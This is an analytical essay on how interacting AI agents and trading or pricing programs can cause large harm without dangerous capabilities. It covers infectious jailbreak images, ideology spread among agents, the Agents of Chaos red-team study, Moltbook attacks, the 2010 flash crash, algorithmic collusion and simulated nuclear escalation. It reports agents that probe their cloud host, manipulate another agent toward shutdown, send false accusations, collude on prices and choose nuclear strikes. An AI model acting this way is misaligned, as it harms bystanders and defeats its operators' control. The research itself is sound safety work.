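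Suppose that one agent in a million has the image, that *β* is 0.8 and that *γ* is 0.1. Each early carrier then passes the image to four others on average, and the equation gives these numbers:

| Round | Agents carrying the image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 400 |
| 30 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 134,000 |
| 50 | 610,000 |
| 60 | 742,000 |

The number levels off at 750,000. The spread would be very hard to notice for the first 20 rounds, since at most one agent in 2,500 carries the image.

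If *γ* were 0.5 instead, the image would die out. Even if 100,000 agents carried it at the start, only about 3,600 would still have it 30 rounds later. The simulations showed a similar effect on a smaller scale. When the researchers cut the albums from ten images to two, so that agents lost the image sooner, the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 fell from 89% to 56% in one set of tests.

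An agent can also carry the image without doing harm. In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading, but agents stopped producing the harmful text or produced similar text that didn't count under the strict scoring.

### Spreading by persuasion

Newer models can spread ideas through ordinary messages, without an altered image. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up teams of six agents to work on a software project. One agent in each team was told to promote an ideology and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as a convert only if it clearly argued for the ideology in the notes it kept for later use.

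Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whale welfare, generally spread regardless of which model the agents ran on. An ideology of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In one example, the agents abandoned their project and began to probe the cloud system they were running on.

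Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". Some of them work at Anthropic, whose models were among those that resisted, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment. They also suggest that more capable models may be less susceptible, though there were exceptions and the models differed in other ways. If more capable models are less susceptible, a capability threshold would single out the agents least likely to pass on a harmful instruction.

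### What live agents have done

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model of the user's choice into a personal agent, with a lasting memory and access to messaging services. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a shared chat service and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The study searched for possible failures and didn't estimate how common they are.

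The clearest case of spread involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to follow a shared document of rules, then edited the document. Ash then removed people from the chat server and tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down. It also sent the document to an agent called Jarvis without being asked. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis obeyed the new rules or passed them to a third agent.

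In another case, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to keep responding to each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got Ash to email all its contacts a false accusation against a named person. Ash also tried to post the accusation publicly but couldn't because its account was suspended.

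Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. One agent refused repeated requests to broadcast malicious instructions to others. An agent called Doug turned down a suspicious request to move a file, noticed that another agent, Mira, had agreed to the same request, and warned Mira, which then adopted a more cautious policy.

These failures didn't depend on any ability that a capability threshold covers. Ash needed only to follow instructions and use the accounts it had. But the harm was minor, humans started each episode, and the study found no long chains like those in the simulations.

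### Exposure on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a more natural place to look for long chains. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents by late February 2026. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, analysed 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts over 17 days. An AI classifier labelled 18% of the posts harmful, mostly for being manipulative or abusive, though it probably overcounted manipulation. About 1.5%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious in a stricter sense. These included attempts to steal login details and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons.

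These figures show what agents may have read, not whether they obeyed it or passed it on. People can also post through agents' accounts. *When Agents Talk* documents two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute, and cites an estimate that humans may influence most active accounts. A few people could therefore have produced some of what looks like spread between agents.

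Other studies suggest that messages could travel quickly on Moltbook but might not have much effect. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding that nearly all active agents became connected within a day, although they mostly broadcast to each other instead of conversing. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of comments were shallow, but that posts attacking or manipulating other agents got six times as much engagement as normal ones. These findings don't establish the value of *β* on Moltbook, because an agent can comment on a malicious post without obeying it.

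### What a spreading instruction could cost

The damage from a spreading instruction is roughly the number of agents it reaches multiplied by the loss each one causes. If it reaches a million agents and each costs its owner $100, the total is $100 million. To reach $100 billion, about where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins, each of those agents would have to cost its owner $100,000.

A billion agents losing $100 each would also be enough. According to Gu and colleagues, if every contact passed the image on and no agent ever lost it, the image would need only about 14 more rounds to reach a billion agents than to reach a million. But there would first have to be a billion connected agents with access to money. If every account in the Moltbook sample had lost $100, the total would have been about $4 million.

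An attacker may be able to reach many agents without any of them passing on instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites reports that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Add-ons, which OpenClaw users call skills, are another shared weak point. Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). If someone exploited a vulnerability in a popular skill, many agents could be exposed at once.

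The loss per agent depends mainly on how much authority the agent has. When someone installs OpenClaw on a personal computer, the agent can by default reach every file, password and service on it. Most owners might lose hundreds or thousands of dollars as a result, but seldom $100,000. If a million agents each caused a $1,000 loss, the total would reach the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's legal framework. A $1 billion loss from personal agents is easier to imagine than severe harm.

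Companies can grant agents much more authority. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that organisations already use agents to answer customers and write code for live products. Hammond and colleagues describe trading agents that handle million-dollar assets. Losses would total $100 billion if 100,000 agents each lost $1 million, or if 100 agents each lost $1 billion.

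Whether an instruction reaches the few agents with the most authority may matter more than how many agents it reaches. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that outsiders can usually contact only a small fraction of an organisation's agents. An instruction could spread from those to agents deeper inside, which may have more authority. There seems to be no public count of how many agents could lose $1 million without human approval. Without one, it is hard to say how close weak agents are to being able to cause severe harm this way.

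### Patches, different models and spending limits

A defender of the reply can argue that ordinary precautions would stop the spread long before it became catastrophic. Owners could patch their agents, agents running on different models wouldn't all act on the same message, and spending limits would cap the losses.

The case for patches is quite good. In the table's example, the spread would die out if at least three-quarters of the agents were immune, and the warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested takes few resources and is almost completely effective. However, someone has to install it on each agent. Reid and colleagues observe that on the open internet, no single organisation can apply controls alone, and they depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

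Patches must also arrive in time. OpenClaw agents check for tasks every 30 minutes by default. If each check counted as one round in the example, 500,000 out of a million agents would carry the instruction within about 24 hours. The real pace would probably be slower, because Shapira and colleagues found that humans prompted most of their agents' actions and that scheduled tasks often failed. But OpenClaw agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an instruction that gets into those notes might stay until someone removes it, which would make *γ* very low.

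How much a mix of models limits the spread depends on how many agents run on the same one. Suppose a share *s* of agents run on a model that obeys the message, and the others neither obey it nor pass it on. The spread dies out if *s* is at most 2*γ*/*β*, which is 25% in the example. If 40% of agents run on the vulnerable model, the message still spreads, but at first it does so at a fifth of the speed it would if all agents ran on that model, and it levels off at 150,000 agents instead of 750,000.

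So variety helps a good deal, but many agents run on the same few models, and one popular model could easily run more than 25% of the agents in some network. In *Agents of Chaos*, four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and the other two on Claude Opus 4.6. A message may also work on several models. Gu and colleagues tested a population split evenly between LLaVA-1.5 and another model, InstructBLIP. The image took over nearly all of the population because they had designed it to work on both models. An attacker can design such a message more easily when fewer models are in common use.

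Agents that share a model don't always behave alike, though. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, yet one refused the request to move a file and the other agreed. But they seemed to share a weakness. When a researcher emailed them claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account, both rejected the claim after checking with that same account. Their agreement was little evidence against the claim, since an impostor would have given the same answer. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can protect every agent that uses it with one fix. Owners who have downloaded a model have to install the fix themselves.

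Developers could also test how easily their models pass on harmful instructions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that tests of single agents can't predict failures that cascade through a group. But *β* describes a single chat between two agents, so a test with two agents could estimate it. The test still wouldn't measure how long agents keep an instruction or which other agents they meet, both of which depend on whoever deploys them. Capability thresholds don't cover this kind of test, because being easily misled is a weakness rather than an ability.

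The defender's strongest answer is spending limits. If every agent needs a human's approval to spend more than $100, a million agents can spend at most $100 million between them without approval, however far the instruction spreads. But a spending limit restricts an agent's authority, and the agent's owner or bank sets it whether or not the model has reached a capability threshold. Spending limits may well prevent severe harm, but that wouldn't be an effect of the thresholds. They also don't stop an agent from deleting files or leaking data, and they don't cap the losses that agents impose on others, for instance when trading programs react to each other's sales.

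## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs reacted to each other's sales in this way on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped nearly 1,000 points, and roughly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

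None of the trading programs could break into a computer, persuade anyone or make a plan. They followed fixed rules and were too simple to be AI agents in the modern sense. But because they would have scored low on any capability test, the crash is the clearest real case against the necessity premise.

### A sale that followed trading volume

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in prices, because a profit on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares.

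At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for this purpose. Worries about European government debt had already made the market volatile and reduced the number of buyers. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

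A busy market can usually absorb a large sale more easily than a quiet one, so a seller that keeps to a small share of the volume shouldn't move the price much. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program could not distinguish these trades from others.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. The rest included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) identified 16 such accounts in the E-mini market, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

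Once these traders had as many contracts as they wanted, they began selling, largely to one another. According to the CFTC and SEC, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other buyers were leaving, and by 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and was still selling.

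At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data. With these firms gone, there were almost no genuine offers to buy to match the sell orders. Small investors had placed many of these orders earlier, to sell automatically if a price fell below a certain level. Some trades took place at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers posted only because they had to quote some price at all times.

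Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000 each. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

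### How resold contracts speed up the selling

If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then resell contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 20,000 in a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts.

A simple model shows how far this can go. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and let *h* be the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within the minute, including the program's own sale. If *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the total volume in minute *t*, the program sells 0.09 × *V*<sub>*t*−1</sub> contracts in that minute, so

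*V*<sub>*t*</sub> = *B* + 0.09 × *h* × *V*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

As long as 0.09 × *h* is less than 1, the volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*h*). With *B* at 10,000, this gives:

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resale) | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 2 | 12,195 | 1,098 | 68 minutes |
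| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 | 46 minutes |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |
| 12 | No limit | No limit | – |

A few resales of each contract make little difference to the volume. When each contract changes hands close to 11 times, the effect becomes very large, because each contract the program sells creates almost enough volume to make it sell another. Above that point, the volume grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell or the buyers run out. The growth takes time, though, and with ten changes of hands the volume would need about 20 minutes to get most of the way to 100,000.

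The real sale was fast. On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. At that pace, the 9% rule would have spread the sale over about two hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May, the program finished in about 20 minutes, which implies that trading volume was at least seven times as high. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using methods that also depended on price and time.

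Resale can't explain all of the extra speed, because the market was unusually busy before the sale began and falling prices drew in other traders. So the model shows how the rule could speed up its own selling, but not how much of the crash this feedback caused. The model also shows that an instruction to stop selling if the price fell by 2%, for example, would have broken the loop, and a program needs no intelligence to follow such an instruction.

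### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the focus on a single seller. It said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because most of the volume cancelled out. A high-frequency trader that buys 1,000 contracts and sells them a second later adds 2,000 to its trading volume but ends up holding none of them. The number of contracts somebody had to hold matters more. By Kirilenko and colleagues' count, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought. The fund's program had sold about 35,000. Traders who act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 between them, so arbitrageurs and similar traders had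 to take most of the rest, and they wanted a lower price. A seller with a small share of the trading could thus account for the whole imbalance, though other sellers who sold the same total would have had the same effect.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, made another criticism. It argued that the program only posted offers and left them for buyers to accept, which would make it a less likely cause. But Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the fund's own trading records and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

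In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. Shortly before the pause, these traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped sharply.

The published paper compares how the holdings of the 16 fast-trading accounts moved with prices, second by second, on Thursday 6 May and on the three days before. The pattern during the fall was almost the same as on the ordinary days. These are correlations, and the 16 accounts may not represent every kind of fast trading. But they suggest that testing one program at a time could miss such dangers. Someone who had studied these traders from Monday to Wednesday could have predicted their behaviour on Thursday fairly well without having any reason to expect a crash.

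A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, arbitrageurs buy it and the gap closes. When they stop, a large seller in one market has to rely on the buyers already there. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research reports that prices for the same shares drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares affected were the first to collapse. *The Flash Crash* acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive. If it is right, part of the cause lay in a connection between traders rather than in any particular trader.

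Five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by "spoofing", which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel (CFTC, 2015). He had modified an ordinary trading program to keep four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price, close enough for others to see but too far away for anyone to accept.

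On the day of the crash, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while trading only 81 contracts. The CFTC announcement *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts the orders at between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20–29% of all visible offers to sell. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, and the U.S. Department of Justice records that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) in the Los Angeles Times.

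Sarao's contribution to the imbalance doesn't show that he caused the crash, and the timing doesn't fit well. He cancelled his orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the E-mini's visible orders and found that offers as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some programs reacted to his orders. In their simulation, the fund's sale and the nervous market were enough to produce a crash.

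They also found that, as the crash began, reports of trades in a large index fund reached the market with a growing delay that nobody had noticed before. When the delay passed 90 seconds, the system labelled the reports as late, and the recovery followed almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when they understood the problem, or the delay may just have been a symptom of frantic trading. This leaves some doubt about whether the five-second pause alone started the recovery.

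None of these accounts requires a program with a dangerous ability, so it matters little to the necessity premise which one is correct. Even Sarao's program deceived other traders only by displaying false orders according to a rule, and the intention to deceive was his. A persuasion threshold based on how well a model changes people's minds would have missed the program.

### How much harm the crash did

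The crash exceeded OpenAI's financial figure for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, only at face value. The $1 trillion loss is the fall in price multiplied by all existing shares, and hardly any of those shares changed hands. A pension fund that kept its $1 billion of shares might have been down $50 million at 2:45 and back to about where it started by 3:08.

People who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, so some sellers got their shares back. But someone whose broker had automatically sold $10,000 of shares at half price still lost $5,000, because a 50% drop was not extreme enough for the trade to be cancelled. The lasting damage was surely a tiny fraction of the trillion dollars, and the crash doesn't refute the strong reading of the reply.

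Defenders can add that the quick recovery wasn't entirely luck. The companies were worth about as much at 2:45 as at 2:30, so anyone who noticed had a good reason to buy. Mistaken prices tend to correct themselves, unlike the spread of a pathogen or the destruction of a power station.

The market's ability to correct itself is less reassuring the longer the correction takes. Many investors borrow to buy shares, and their lenders can demand repayment when prices fall. If prices had stayed low for a day or two, some of these investors would have had to sell, pushing prices down further, and a bank or a fund might have failed before the market recovered. By most accounts, the exchange's pause in trading helped stop the fall. Nothing in the trading programs would have prevented them from continuing, and a capability test would have cleared every one of them.

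The defenders also answer that financial rules are the right remedy for financial crashes, and they are probably correct. For instance, regulators banned stub quotes later in 2010, which directly removed one source of absurd prices. But such a rule, like a spending limit, restricts what a program is allowed to do, so its success would be a reason to narrow the defenders' reply to exclude markets.

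More capable agents would have helped with one of the mistakes in the crash and perhaps made another more common. An agent with some understanding of markets would probably have noticed that the price was collapsing and slowed the fund's sale. However, the firms that stopped trading had noticed that something was wrong. Stopping was a sensible way for each firm to protect itself, but together they removed the buyers that everyone else needed.

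### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

The flash crash was sudden, and nearly everyone noticed it. Programs can also cause harm together slowly, and customers may never find out. Companies that agree to keep prices high break the law in most countries, but pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program began with no knowledge of the market. In every round, it received the latest prices, chose its own, and recorded the resulting profit. It sometimes chose a price at random, but less often as it learned. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

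The researchers measured the outcome with

Δ = (π − π<sub>*N*</sub>) / (π<sub>*M*</sub> − π<sub>*N*</sub>)

where π is the average profit that the programs earned, π<sub>*N*</sub> is the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>*M*</sub> is the profit if the firms set prices together like a single monopolist. Perfect competition in this sense gives a Δ of 0, and a perfect cartel gives 1. If each firm would earn $100,000 by competing and $150,000 in a cartel, a Δ of 0.8 means that it earns $140,000.

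With two programs, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so extra competitors helped customers but did not restore competition.

High profits alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting a rival is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then raised their prices gradually over the next several rounds. This short price war made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels use the same threat to keep their members in line, and the programs had learned it by trial and error.

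The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that stayed the same. A real company would lose a lot of money while its program experimented, and its rivals and customers would change in the meantime. These were good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to real shops.

Language models weaken that objection because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pairs of GPT-4 agents given a similar task reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, with no special training. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Agents charged more when their instructions stressed long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units, although neither version suggested cooperating with a rival. The agents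 often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars.

Before this experiment, the researchers tested whether various models could find the best price for a firm without competitors. GPT-4 did well and several weaker models did badly. So this harm requires some ability, which is broadly consistent with the reply. But no developer is likely to set a capability threshold for the ability to choose a sensible price.

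The German petrol stations mentioned earlier suggest that something similar happens in practice. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station altered its prices. The 28% rise in margins came only where both local stations had adopted the software, and only after about a year, roughly as expected if the programs needed time to learn. The researchers could have misclassified individual stations, and their data can't show what the programs had learned.

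The harm is real but small for each driver. Suppose a station earns 8 cents on a litre and its margin rises by 28%. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year then pays about €22 more. The annual cost would reach €100 billion only with 4.5 billion such drivers. If similar software set rents, grocery prices and air fares, the total might become very large, but it would build up over years and regulators could reverse it. OpenAI's conditions for tracking an ability would exclude harm of that kind.

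### Language models as traders

Trading programs can also learn to hold back from competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learn by trial and error and found that they came to earn excessive profits in two ways. Some learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, much as Calvano's programs did. Others learned badly, and gave up aggressive trading for good after a few unlucky losses. Because they all shared this bias, they all stayed cautious and profited together. These profits came from a shared weakness, which is almost the reverse of what a capability threshold is meant to detect.

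Unlike the trading programs of 2010, agents based on language models can read the news, explain their decisions and follow instructions in ordinary words. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market with such agents. Told to act as bargain hunters, trend followers or market makers, they kept to their roles consistently, and the market produced both reasonable prices and bubbles. An agent that follows instructions this closely is predictable, but if a fund told it to sell 9% of the recent volume regardless of price, it might do exactly that. Similar instructions can also lead many agents to trade in the same direction at once.

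In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve System, used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which people see others buying or selling and have to decide whether to trust their own information. The models followed the crowd less often than people had, which is encouraging, but they could still be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do so. The experiments covered single decisions in a laboratory, so they give little idea of what would happen in a falling market where each sale makes the next more likely.

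Financial authorities have mostly worried about agents that resemble one another. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that wide use of the same models and data could make firms' trades more alike and worsen a crisis. It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poor oversight of models.

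In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without their managers intending or noticing this. An agent would need more foresight to do that than any program had in 2010, so testing a single model might give some warning. Such a test would give no warning of the risk from agents that merely make similar trades.

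These are assessments of what might happen, and neither body claimed that language models had already caused a crash. The Financial Stability Board found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI, partly because they lacked comparable data. Without such data, a regulator can't easily find out how many funds would sell on the advice of the same model.

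## Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

Share prices recovered quickly in 2010 because the companies behind them were unharmed. The damage from a nuclear strike could not be repaired in a comparable way. An agent would need very little skill to cause a strike if a state had authorized it to order a launch, because governments have already built the weapons and crews train to carry out valid orders. Nuclear command is therefore the obvious place to test the objection that weak agents can cause only modest losses.

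All the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries, or ask them to advise real ones, and record what they choose. The models control no real weapons, and there is no real crisis to check the results against.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, each run by an AI agent, for 14 turns representing one day each. Some countries wanted to expand, while others wanted to preserve the existing order. In each simulation, all eight agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

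On each turn, an agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from disarmament and trade deals to invasion, a tactical nuclear strike and a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages. Another model then summarised the consequences for all the agents. The agents were told in their instructions that their actions would have real-world consequences.

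The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, *x*, from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike, and scored them with

score = 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4

This gives scores of −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60, so one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 military exercises or similar acts of posturing. The agents never saw the scores.

Each model played ten simulations in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, and none became significantly more peaceful over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score per country rose from about 10 to 26. The timing of escalation was hard to predict, and in some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

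GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear weapon. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Eight GPT-3.5 agents took nearly 600 actions in each two-week simulation, so they launched 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation on average. The strikes may have been concentrated in a few of the ten simulations.

About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes, in one case with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." I wouldn't read much warlike intent into this, because the model also wrote a lot of nonsense. Two of the 27 options were nuclear, so an agent that always had both available and chose at random would launch 7.4% of the time. Such an agent would be below every capability threshold, but a state that gave it launch authority would be in great danger.

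### A ladder with 30 rungs

Newer models are much more competent, but they still escalate. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and each against itself, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each game was between two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army.

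On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender (−95) to an all-out nuclear attack on population centres (1,000), with a return to pre-crisis positions at 0 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not these values.

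In 95% of the games, at least one side went to 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Two of the rungs above 450 are threats rather than strikes, so the share of games in which a model used a weapon may be slightly lower. The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) instead refers to the share of games in which both sides made alerts and threats.

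All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only by accident. The game gave any action at the nuclear level a 5–15% chance of moving up the ladder by one to three rungs, and GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 on the ladder in one game and 725 in the other. Claude often threatened cities but never went to all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The rules partly explain this. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore gave up territory, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Real leaders have reasons to back down that this game left out.

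Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to draw firm statistical conclusions about every finding. According to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, the study had not been peer-reviewed.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with and without a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. On the last turn of one game that it was losing, it acknowledged the danger of nuclear use in its reasoning but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

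However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one scenario with a deadline, both models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Another included a warning of a plot to overthrow the government. The scenarios without deadlines concerned the loyalty of allies or a shift in world power. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. He reports in an appendix that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the deadline wasn't enforced, which supports his interpretation, but he gives no figures. Running the same scenarios with and without deadlines would separate the two effects.

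Whatever the cause, a tester who saw only the games without deadlines could easily have concluded that GPT-5.2 was safe to consult in a crisis.

### Disposition, repetition and reaction

These results are evidence of interaction risk only if the agents' effect on one another contributed to the escalation. A model might tend to use nuclear weapons regardless of its opponent. Researchers could test this by comparing games against another model with games against a fixed script. Neither Rivera's study nor Payne's reports such a comparison.

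Rivera and colleagues came closest when they stopped the agents from sending messages and, separately, removed the record of past actions. Neither change significantly changed the average escalation score. But the agents still learned what the others had done, so they could react to it.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a ten-round contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. There was no live opponent. The first nine rounds were scripted, and each model chose only the last move. GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the language of the prompt and on whether its side was losing, level or winning. The model's own disposition was enough to produce these launches, since no opponent was reacting to it.

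The test made launching very attractive, since the other side couldn't retaliate and a launch won the game immediately. Civilians and morality were also deliberately left out of the instructions. Because the decision came in the final round, the test resembles Payne's deadline games more than his open-ended ones.

Other models were more restrained, but small changes could affect whether they launched. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, launched 90% of the time when its side was losing and never when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when its side was winning and the prompt told it to reason in English. When an otherwise identical prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the figure fell to 37%. A developer that tested the model in only one language could badly misjudge how likely it is to launch.

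Repetition also matters. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on single decisions, again with no opponent to react. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of their answers, but nuclear use alone in at most 1.9%. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in the game would be

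1 − 0.981<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.45

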